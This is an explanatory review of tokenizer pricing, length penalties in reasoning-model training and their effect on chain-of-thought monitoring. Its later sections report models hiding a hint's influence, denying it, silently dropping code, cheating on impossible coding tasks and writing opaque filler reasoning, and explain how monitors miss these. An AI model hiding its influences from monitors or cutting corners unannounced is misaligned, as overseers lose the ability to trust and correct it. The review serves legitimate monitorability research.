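The change also increased the number of tokens that prose takes relative to digits. If the ratios in the table hold, a chain of thought that had 1,000 tokens of English prose and 200 tokens of digits under the old tokenizer now has about 1,310 tokens of prose and still 200 of digits.

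It would be hard to tell from these two models whether the new token counts changed how Claude reasons, because much else changed at the same time. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings and used tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test. The case does show that a developer may accept a higher token count for what it considers a better model.

### Charging by the character

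Charging per token also means that customers have to trust the provider's token count. The customer sees the text and the count, but only the provider sees which tokens the model generated. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", generated as two tokens, Dam / ascus. The provider could report Da / ma / s / cus and charge for four. The customer would receive the same word and could not prove the overcharge.

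Competition could make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half of a rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens, and earn as much from each response while attracting more customers. The paper argues that this incentive exists and that small providers with little reputation to lose may find it tempting, but it doesn't accuse any company of overreporting tokens.

Providers could be required to disclose the probability of each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible tokenization. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible tokenization is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens and checks whether the model could have produced the result. The program allowed larger overcharges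 when the model could choose from more unlikely tokens. For a small Llama model set to write with high variety, the overcharge reached 11.2% when the model could choose from the most likely tokens making up 99% of the probability. When the limit was 90%, the overcharge fell to 0.28%.

Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider could profit by reporting the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of any token must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the bill depends only on the length of the text. The proof assumes that the price of a response is the sum of the prices of its tokens, as it is today.

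A provider would set the new per-character price by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its past responses. At $40 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the price would be $10 per million characters. The provider's average profit margin would stay the same, but its costs would still depend on tokens, so some responses would earn more than others. In a test with the small Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin would have made a profit on 92.4% of responses. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English.

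Under such a scheme, Anthropic would have had to change its listed price, not just its tokenizer, to raise the cost of existing English text. A provider would also profit from fitting more text into each token, because it would do less computation for the same revenue.

Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model more verbose. It also does little to protect customers when the reasoning is hidden, because they can't count the characters in text they can't see. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits.

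### A bill does not train a model

Training uses the reward, including any length penalty, to adjust the model. Billing happens after the model has written its response and doesn't change the model, so two models with the same training would write the same reasoning even if their owners charged different prices for them.

Prices can still influence training through the developer, who may add or strengthen a length penalty if customers complain about long, costly reasoning. A developer's incentive to do so depends on how the company charges. A company that sells tokens earns more when its model writes more, while one that sells monthly subscriptions must pay for every extra token itself. Customers can also choose a lower effort setting or ask for a shorter response, neither of which requires further training.

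The vocabulary matters more directly when the training reward penalizes each token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A correct rollout of 5,000 tokens scores 0.5. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 31% more tokens, the rollout has 6,550 tokens and scores 0.345. If the token count of every wording rises by that same 31%, the effect is the same as raising the penalty by 31%. The reward then favors shorter text more strongly, but it gives no new advantage to one wording over another of the same length.

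An uneven change in token counts can alter which wording scores best. Suppose a model can write a step in 20 tokens of prose or as an equation, mostly digits, in 22. The prose gets a slightly smaller penalty. If the prose then takes 31% more tokens, or about 26, and the equation still takes 22, the equation gets the smaller penalty. A developer could offset a uniform rise by lowering the penalty per token, but correcting a shift in relative token counts would mean counting something other than tokens.

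## How do length penalties work, and what do models cut?

A reward that subtracts a fixed amount per token penalizes hard problems most, because they need long reasoning even without wasted tokens. Most published length penalties avoid this by comparing a rollout's length with, for example, a target or the lengths of other attempts at the same problem. These penalties all count tokens and ignore wording, so only experiments can show what a model cuts to shorten its reasoning.

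### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use this reward:

reward = correct × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for the same problem. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. α sets the strength of the penalty.

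Suppose a model produces three correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Their mean length is 1,500 and the standard deviation is about 408, so z is −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and σ(z) is 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. With α = 0.4, their rewards are 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. The reward for a correct rollout is always above 0.6, whatever its length, and the reward for a wrong one is 0.

Policy-gradient training then makes a rollout more likely if it did better than the others, and less likely if it did worse. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward to get its advantage. The table shows the advantages for the three correct rollouts alone and with a wrong fourth rollout added.

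| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, correct rollouts only | Advantage, with a wrong fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, correct | 0.91 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| 1,500 tokens, correct | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.27 |
| 2,000 tokens, correct | 0.69 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | n/a | −0.80 |

When the model solves a problem every time, the rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, so training makes the longest rollout less likely even though its answer is right. When some rollouts fail, correctness matters more, but training still reinforces the shortest correct rollout more than three times as strongly as the longest correct one.

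A length penalty reinforces every token in the shortest rollout equally, whether the rollout was short because it skipped a check, dropped articles or used a better method.

This penalty never reaches a point where the text is short enough. Correct rollouts of 100, 150 and 200 tokens earn the same 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69 as the ones in the example. (For the same reason, a tokenizer that lengthened every rollout by the same proportion would not change the rewards.)

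Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the best model under this reward still answers every question correctly. The proof assumes that the model can learn a separate response to each problem. Real models learn general habits, and a short style can get a higher average reward even if it leads to more mistakes. For example, if a short style produces correct answers 80% of the time and each one gets a reward of 0.91, the average reward is 0.73. If a thorough style produces correct answers 95% of the time and each one gets 0.69, the average is only 0.66.

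Many training algorithms also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the effect of α. With α = 0.04, the three correct rollouts would earn 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, but the division would make their advantages as large as with α = 0.4. Arora and Zanette left the division out because length and accuracy both fell sharply when they tried it.

### Limits, switches and targets

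In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a hard limit on length. The training software keeps only the first L tokens of each rollout and checks them for an answer. The reward is 1 if they contain a correct answer and 0 otherwise, even if the rollout would have reached the correct answer a hundred tokens later. They state the limit in the prompt and lower it in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. Shortening a rollout that already fits within the limit does not increase its reward.

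The timing of a penalty matters too. Moonshot added a length term only in a later stage of training Kimi k1.5. The term ran from +0.5 for the shortest rollout in a group to −0.5 for the longest, and long wrong answers also lost points. When Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied this term from the start of training on logic puzzles in *Shorten After You're Right*, the rollouts soon collapsed to very short outputs and accuracy became unstable. They argue that a model has to explore long and varied attempts before it finds methods that work, and that an early penalty stops it from exploring.

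Their own version is a "lazy" penalty. It adds this term to the reward of a correct rollout of length l:

- 0.5, if the rollout is at most 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct one;
- 0.5 − (l − l_min)/(l_max − l_min), if it is longer than that.

Here l_min and l_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts get no length term. The term also switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch of problems is more than five percentage points below its best so far.

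*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximize reward under the constraint that its average rollout length stays at or below a target, T. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and a rollout of length L then loses λ × max(0, L/T − 1). A rollout shorter than T gets no penalty and no bonus. After each training step, λ rises if the average length is above T and falls if it is below. In one run with a target of 4,000 tokens, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, because the model had learned to stay under the target.

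The next table applies each penalty to the same three correct rollouts, assuming that a right answer is worth 1 before any length term.

| Penalty | Setting | 1,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | α = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Hou and colleagues | limit of 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | accuracy stable | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | accuracy has dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
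| Li and colleagues | target of 1,250, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

### How much shorter, and at what cost

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 3,200 maths problems and only 100 training steps. The table gives the average number of tokens per response, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Original | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
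|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 1,626 (92.6%) | 1,346 (93.6%) | 813 (91.7%) | 249 (88.9%) | 106 (82.3%) |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 4,044 (93.3%) | 3,340 (92.7%) | 2,824 (92.1%) | 1,978 (88.3%) | 1,719 (83.3%) |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 13,173 (55.7%) | 11,725 (53.7%) | 10,893 (51.3%) | 9,209 (53.3%) | 9,832 (51.3%) |

A mild penalty halved the reasoning on school problems at a cost of one point of accuracy. The strongest penalty removed 93% of it and cost ten points. On competition problems the model kept most of its length. (AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points there mean little.)

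Even with no length penalty (α = 0), the text became 17% shorter on the two easier tests. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because correct rollouts are typically shorter than wrong ones, so a reward for correctness alone also favours brevity. Without a penalty, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters cut its MATH-500 reasoning by 35%, but it wrote almost twice as much on GSM8K and got more answers right. So when researchers compare a penalized model only with the original, they credit the penalty with some changes that ordinary training would have produced anyway.

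Other methods gave these results. Hou et al. and Li et al. each averaged their results over four sets of maths problems, and Wu et al. used AIME 2025.

| Study | Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, limit cut to 2,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| Hou and colleagues, limit cut to 2,000 | QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |
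| Li and colleagues, target 4,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15,727 → 5,873 | 33.1% → 33.9% |
| Li and colleagues, target 12,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19,553 → 14,428 | 75.5% → 74.6% |
| Li and colleagues, target 8,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19,553 → 12,042 | 75.5% → 70.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, limit 16,000 or less | Qwen3-8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.8% → 67.1% |

The small DeepSeek model could write nearly two thirds less text and still improve slightly. It had been trained only to imitate a reasoning model, without reinforcement learning, so it had the most to gain from any further training. QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, dropped three points.

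Yuan and colleagues found that on puzzles involving two to eight people, a model given ordinary training averaged 2,632 tokens and 79% accuracy, while one trained with the lazy penalty averaged 535 tokens and 93% accuracy. In three sets of maths experiments, the penalty cut the final length by 20% to 45% with little change in accuracy.

Length penalties also shorten reasoning in subjects where they weren't applied. Hou and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model only on maths, but its reasoning on graduate-level science questions also fell from 10,072 tokens to 4,639, with no loss of accuracy. All of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may have less padding to cut.

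### When shorter becomes too short

Wu and colleagues spent about 200,000 GPU hours testing which training choices make length penalties fail. In their runs, length fell steeply at first, typically from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, then levelled off while accuracy recovered. Training only on problems that the model usually got wrong led to a collapse, because correct answers were so rare that the model learned to write less but not to solve the problems.

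In one of their examples, the task is to find the area covered by a disc of radius 1 as its centre moves along a line 5 units long. The answer is 10 + π, or about 13. The model trained on easier problems reached this answer after a long, repetitive discussion. The model trained on hard problems wrote a tidy explanation with headings that is much easier to read, but it left out the area added by the disc's movement and answered 3, roughly the area of the disc alone.

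Too much reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods on maths and code, and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, but a model's most common answer keeps improving as the reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving the right answer four times and six different wrong ones. Its most common answer is right, although any single attempt is probably wrong. With longer reasoning, individual attempts seem to scatter more widely around the most common answer.

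For responses shorter than the peak, Lee and colleagues propose the token complexity hypothesis, that each question has a minimum length and a model answers correctly exactly when its response reaches it. They estimated each minimum by finding the length cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones across their 31 instructions. These cutoffs correctly classified 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong, depending on the model and the test.

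That figure overstates the support for the hypothesis, because Lee and colleagues fitted each cutoff to the same answers it then classified. If a model gets a question right under 29 of the 31 instructions, a cutoff of zero already classifies 94% of its answers correctly. The rule also implies that extra length never hurts, which conflicts with a peak in accuracy at an intermediate length. The rule may hold for the prompted models of 2024, which wrote a few hundred tokens, but fail for reasoning models that write thousands.

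If the hypothesis is roughly right, a penalty could in principle save many tokens without changing the wording. GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens on MATH-500 by default and 505 when told to be concise. Lee and colleagues calculate that it could have reached its best accuracy with 172 if it had used only the minimum each question needed. Most of that saving would come from writing less on easy questions, which is also where Arora and Zanette's model made its largest cuts.

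### Checks go first

Hou and colleagues publish the small DeepSeek model's solutions to two problems, each solved before and after training with the hard limit. One problem is about the perimeter of a hexagon, and the other is an equation with a square root. The table shows how each solution used its tokens.

| Part of the solution | Hexagon, before | Hexagon, after | Equation, before | Equation, after |
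|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 64 | 61 | 98 | 100 |
| Solving it | 441 | 230 | 455 | 418 |
| Checking the answer | 511 | 57 | 1,216 | 132 |
| Total | 1,016 | 348 | 1,769 | 650 |

In both cases the model cut its checks from four to one. Removing those checks accounts for 86% of the tokens saved across the two problems, and on the equation the solution itself barely changed. The researchers chose these examples, but their broader counts on MATH-500 are consistent with them. They had GPT-4o label each step of the model's solutions. Before training, the model explored alternatives, reassessed earlier work or presented the final answer in half of the steps. After training, it did so in about a quarter, and a larger share of the steps were calculations or uses of known theorems.

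They also counted particular words and phrases per thousand tokens. "Wait", "hold on" and other signs of hesitation or backtracking became much rarer. "Let me confirm" and "double-check" fell slightly, while "therefore" and "let me compute" rose slightly. The increase in "therefore" is evidence against the prediction that dispensable words like it would be cut first.

On harder problems, from AIME 2024 and 2025, the model Li and colleagues studied seems to have backtracked about as often per token as before. Words such as "recheck" and "wait" fell from 9.4 to 3.7, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model gave up redundant reflection. But these appear to be counts per response, and the responses shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the rate per thousand tokens went from about 0.56 to 0.60. Perhaps backtracking is padding on MATH-500 and necessary on AIME, where first attempts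 often fail.

Signpost words such as "first", "second" and "step" became less frequent as the text got shorter, falling from about 1.8 to 1.5 per thousand tokens. They help readers follow a long calculation, though they contribute little to the calculation itself.

Models cut checks before grammar partly because removing a check raises the reward much more. For the 1,500-token rollout in the first example, with the mean and standard deviation held fixed, removing a 431-token check (the length of one of the checks on the equation) raises the reward by about 0.10, while removing twelve articles raises it by about 0.003. A model also varies in how often it checks its work but rarely drops articles by chance, so training has many more examples with fewer checks to reinforce than examples with missing articles.

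The balance could shift later in training. Once the rollouts are down to 100, 150 and 200 tokens, dropping twelve articles from the 150-token one raises its reward by about 0.03, ten times as much as before. Under a penalty that compares rollouts, small cuts in wording matter more after the model has made the large cuts. A hard limit does not have this effect on text that already fits within it.

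### Which cuts are harmless?

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether longer reasoning helps when the plan stays the same. They sampled many responses from each of 25 models and paired short ones with long ones that took the same approach to the same question and had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, the longer responses were half a percentage point less accurate across thirteen independently trained reasoning models, but about two points more accurate for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family.

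A language model then labelled the function of the extra text, without being told which answers were right. Checking was more common where the longer version got the right answer and the shorter one didn't. In the DeepSeek family, substituting the answer back into the problem was also more common in those cases. Restating and elaborating made no difference to whether the longer version did better.

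A penalty would therefore do least harm if it removed restatement and kept useful checks. In Hou and colleagues' counts, the small DeepSeek model lost many checks, and its accuracy held up only because most of them were repeats. Four of the five training studies used DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the one family of reasoning models in which Wang and Reid found a benefit from length, so the accuracy losses in those four studies may be slightly larger than they would be for other reasoning models.

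In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave models concise and wordy versions of written solutions. The wordy versions usually led to slightly more correct answers. Padding the concise version to a similar length with fluent but irrelevant text did not produce the same gain. The filler experiments described earlier found gains for models that wrote no reasoning, so extra positions may matter less when a model already has working to read.

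### Do grammar and ordinary wording survive?

Most of the evidence suggests that models trained with length penalties cut whole lines of thought rather than small words. Arora and Zanette asked their 7-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. The original model wrote more than a page, bringing in apples, fingers, Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid. The version trained with the strongest length penalty reasoned in three sentences, one of which was "Next, I add these two numbers together." It still used articles and even some padding.

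Wu and colleagues give the clearest example of dropped words. Their trained model worked out a binomial coefficient with phrases such as "Computing numerator" and "Then divide by 6", and ended with a check that began "Wait perhaps". The original model wrote full sentences with "Hmm" and "Let me think". The new version reads like a student's notes, and anyone who could follow the original could follow it. Length may not be the only cause, because the training run reused rollouts from much older versions of the model, which also made the model's choice of tokens far more random.

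Short notes give readers less context for recovering something they missed. Wang and Reid hid every number in their concise and wordy solutions and had models complete the problems again. The advantage of the wordy versions roughly tripled, because they still described how the quantities were related, while the concise versions were little more than rows of placeholders. The readers in this test were language models, but a person who loses track of a terse calculation has the same difficulty.

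Researchers seldom measure readability directly. The main experiments by Arora and Zanette, Yuan and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues focus on accuracy and length. Of the five studies, only the one by Hou and colleagues reports a readability test, and it uses a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instead of human readers. They used the model to calculate perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

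| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.37 | 2.24 |

These figures are good evidence against a widespread loss of grammar, which would have made the text harder to predict. They are weaker evidence that a person could follow the argument, because a muddled passage can consist of very predictable words. The small rise for DeepScaleR may have occurred without any change of style, because repeated checks are easy to predict and removing them raises the average surprisal of the remaining text.

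None of the published examples contains a private code, in which a familiar word has taken on a new meaning, but the methods would probably miss one. Counting a fixed list of words can't reveal a new use of a word outside the list. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so if one token in a thousand were a code word with a surprisal of 15 bits, the small DeepSeek model's score would rise only from 1.91 to about 1.93.

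## Do shorter chains of thought tell a monitor less?

A shortened chain of thought can be easy to read and still give a monitor very little information. In one problem from Arora and Zanette, Kathy changes half of her $300 into pounds and half into euros, and the model has to work out how many more euros than pounds she gets. After training with a length penalty of α = 0.2, the model reasoned that $150 comes to about 91.46 pounds or 113.64 euros, a difference of 22. After training with the strongest penalty, α = 0.4, its reasoning listed three general steps without any numbers, such as "Next, convert each amount to the respective currency", and the model did the arithmetic in its answer.

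In Emmons and colleagues' terms, this reasoning is legible but has lost coverage. A monitor that reads the whole response misses nothing, because the numbers appear in the answer. The loss is more serious if the missing step appears nowhere in the response, as can happen when the model takes its answer from a source it should have ignored. Researchers test for this by planting such a source.

### The hint test

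The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. If the model switches from another option to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges it.

Some switches happen by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI by Guan, Wang and colleagues, shows how to allow for this. Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time without any hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The researcher sees only the rise from 25% to 85%, which proves that the hint caused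 at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. The true share is 80 of 85, or 94%. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the hinted answers. A simple count of switches doesn't allow for chance, so it penalizes a model for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

### Two scoring rules, opposite results

Arora and Zanette ran a hint test on their two small DeepSeek models and reported that length penalties made the reasoning less faithful. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained a keyword such as "Stanford" or "professor".

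In early 2026, two researchers found the opposite during a two-week research sprint. They trained Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths problems with the same penalty, which compares each correct rollout with the other correct ones. They then ran the hint test on about 5,000 questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. A language model judged the reasoning and passed it only if the tested model had written that its answer depended on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in both models. It also rose in the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

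Suppose a chain of thought mentions that a professor prefers D, includes a promise to work the problem out independently, and ends with D as the answer. It passes the keyword test because it mentions the professor, but fails the stricter test because it denies the professor's influence. When the two researchers counted mentions instead, their figures matched the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models.

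Both results can be true of the same model. In this invented example, a penalty lowers one rate and raises the other:

| Out of 100 switches to the hinted answer | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 60 | 50 |
| Reasoning says the answer depended on it | 20 | 30 |

The stricter rule is closer to the definition of faithfulness. But in real use, a monitor is rarely told in advance what influence to look for, and even a passing mention of a professor gives it something to investigate. Fewer mentions can therefore make monitoring harder, even as open admissions become more common.

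The rate also differed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so the two researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier figures. In their main tests they put the hint in the middle, where it caused the most switches. Faithfulness rates are therefore hard to compare between studies, and the change within a single study is more informative.

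### Does length explain the gain?

Anthropic researchers had already noticed that shorter chains of thought tended to be more faithful in the hint test. A length penalty might raise the faithfulness rate just by making a model write short responses more often.

To check this, the two researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's responses by length and measured how faithful the original model was in each group. They then calculated what its overall rate would have been if its responses had the same mix of lengths as the penalized model's. Suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short responses and 20% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 30%. If a penalty makes 80% of responses short and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 36%. If the penalized model's actual rate is 45%, the change in length explains six points of the 15-point gain but not the other nine.

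In the real data, response length left about 59% of the gain in faithfulness unexplained at the strongest penalty. Among responses of similar length, the penalized models were still more faithful than the original. A shift towards shorter responses could explain the other 41%, but the calculation doesn't prove that it did.

The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input, phrasing the question both positively and negatively to cancel out any general tendency to say yes. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, penalized models were more likely to admit using it. This held even when a penalized model read the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the difference did not come only from what the penalized model had written.

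They found no convincing explanation. The training problems were ordinary maths questions without hints, and the length penalty applied only to correct solutions, so nothing in training directly rewarded a model for stating what had influenced its answer.

### A monitor that caught less

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reach several target chain-of-thought lengths. Little also ran the training with the same rewards for correctness and format but no length penalty, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of reinforcement learning in general.

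The hints still influenced the models about as often as before, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions mostly held steady. But with the shortest target, the share of hint use that a monitor caught fell from 69% to 49% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 48% for the smaller one. The training would have looked successful to someone who checked only accuracy and token counts.

Little also controlled for length by deleting random sentences from the original model's reasoning until it was as short as the penalized model's. The penalized reasoning disclosed the hint 7 to 35 percentage points less often than these shortened versions, for both models and on all five benchmarks. So the penalty removed more evidence of the hint than random cuts did.

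This control is demanding because long reasoning often repeats itself. If three sentences mention the hint and each has a 60% chance of deletion, at least one mention survives about 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a single mention. A model that learns to say everything once could therefore do worse than the randomly cut text, even if it doesn't deliberately omit the hint. The sprint's control avoids this problem by comparing short responses with others that were short to begin with. However, repetition doesn't explain the fall in the monitor's catch rate, which Little measured on the full text.

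Scoring seems unlikely to explain the whole disagreement either, since Little's monitor also looked for use of the hint and not just a keyword. Heavier compression doesn't explain it, because the sprint cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, while Little's shortest target was 30%. The training questions may matter more. The sprint trained only on maths, whereas Little seems to have trained on multiple-choice questions like those in the main test, which used held-out questions from MMLU-Pro-R and treated the other four benchmarks as tests of transfer. Little's penalty would then have acted directly on the kind of reasoning in which a hint would later appear.

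Little's result bears more directly on monitoring because it measures what a monitor catches, but the sprint covered more model families. Together they suggest that a length penalty can remove the evidence of an influence, depending on the training and the scoring method. Scoring both sets of models with the same judge would show how much of the disagreement comes from the training and how much from the scoring.

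### Shortcuts, stated and unstated

The sprint also found side effects outside the hint test. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained a single error, "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the penalized model. In half of its failures, the penalized model checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. When told to think step by step, the penalized model went back to checking word by word.

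A monitor could have seen this shortcut, because the model chose its method at the start of its reasoning. A second shortcut was harder to see. The researchers told the model to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. On two of these tasks, the most heavily penalized model wrote the new function correctly but often copied the class only up to where the old method had been, leaving out the rest. A language model reading the chain of thought could not detect that code would be missing.

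The missing methods needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need one, the model's performance recovered fully. The researchers regard the omissions as mild laziness, since the model still made every important change. But a user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose working code. The length penalty counted answer tokens as well as reasoning tokens, so training also favoured shorter answers.

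Other changes were small. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalized models refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often, but their compliance rate hardly changed. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judge that read only the answers found no clear change in confusion, hostility or made-up facts.

### OpenAI's broader tests

The hint test covers only one kind of influence. Guan and colleagues built a much wider set of tests, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

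- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, as the hint test does, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions. If every correct route uses the Chinese remainder theorem, for instance, the monitor has to find signs of the theorem in the reasoning.
- Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

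The score is the share of true cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. One that flags cases at random with 50% probability scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes the same point formally. The reasoning must carry some information about the output, but that isn't enough, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or judge it badly. A stronger monitor can help with terse wording, but it can't read steps the model didn't write down.

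Across the full set of tests, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed broadly steady, with a noticeable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the models wrote. In the o3 run, scores fell on two simple hint tests, probably because the model reasoned less on those questions. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but they stress that they studied only two runs.

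Another experiment deliberately rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model first wrote much shorter chains of thought, which accounted for most of the drop in monitorability. After their length levelled off, monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

### Thinking time is not a training penalty

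OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but this doesn't establish that length penalties do harm. Most of the differences in length came from effort settings, which change how long the same trained model reasons. A length penalty changes the model itself, and may change what it writes at any given length.

Suppose each sentence of a model's reasoning has a 2% chance of mentioning a hint. A chain of 20 sentences will mention it at least once about 33% of the time, and a chain of 100 sentences about 87% of the time. The longer chain is easier to monitor, even though each of its sentences is no more likely to mention the hint. Training with a length penalty could also raise or lower the 2%. The sprint's results suggest that open admissions rise, while Little's suggest that disclosure falls.

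Length also varies for reasons unrelated to openness. A model may have to write out more steps to solve a hard problem, which gives a monitor more to read. This may be why longer reasoning was easier to monitor across OpenAI's tests overall, while shorter reasoning was more faithful in the hint test.

The two large training runs can't show whether a length penalty makes chains of thought less informative to a monitor, because they involved different models rather than one model trained with and without the penalty. Guan and colleagues expect a length penalty to do some harm in principle, since it rewards a model for leaving out anything it doesn't need for the final answer. For example, the model can answer D without stating that a professor's remark determined its choice.

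### The monitorability tax

Developers can choose effort settings that use more computation to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training computation as the smallest. They found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often nearly match the ability of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and, in some comparisons, the small loss of ability a monitorability tax. Users may also have to wait longer, which the comparison left out.

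The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend. They also measured ability on maths, science and coding, the same subjects as in training, so the trade-off might be different on unfamiliar tasks.

Follow-up questions are a cheaper way to recover missing information. After a model had answered, the researchers asked, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had thought only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, without the reasoning. A developer could run a model with short reasoning most of the time and pay for more tokens only when a response needs closer inspection.

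### What stronger penalties might do

The experiments that isolate a length penalty used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model can do more within a single run, so it may be able to leave out steps that a smaller one has to write down. The sprint also trained its models for only 100 to 160 training steps. Its researchers could not shorten the reasoning further without damaging the models' abilities, but they thought others could with more practice.

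In every version of Qwen3-4B they tested, faithfulness was highest at roughly the same response length and lower for shorter or longer responses. A penalty strong enough to push most responses below that length could therefore reduce faithfulness, even if milder penalties had raised it.

Hints are also unusually easy for a model to leave out of its chain of thought, because following one requires no intermediate steps. A model would be less able to deceive a user over many steps without writing down some of its plan, so a length penalty that removes mentions of a professor's remark might still leave much of the plan visible. Testing this would require two copies of a large model, trained alike except for the length penalty, and tasks in which the misbehaviour itself requires long reasoning.

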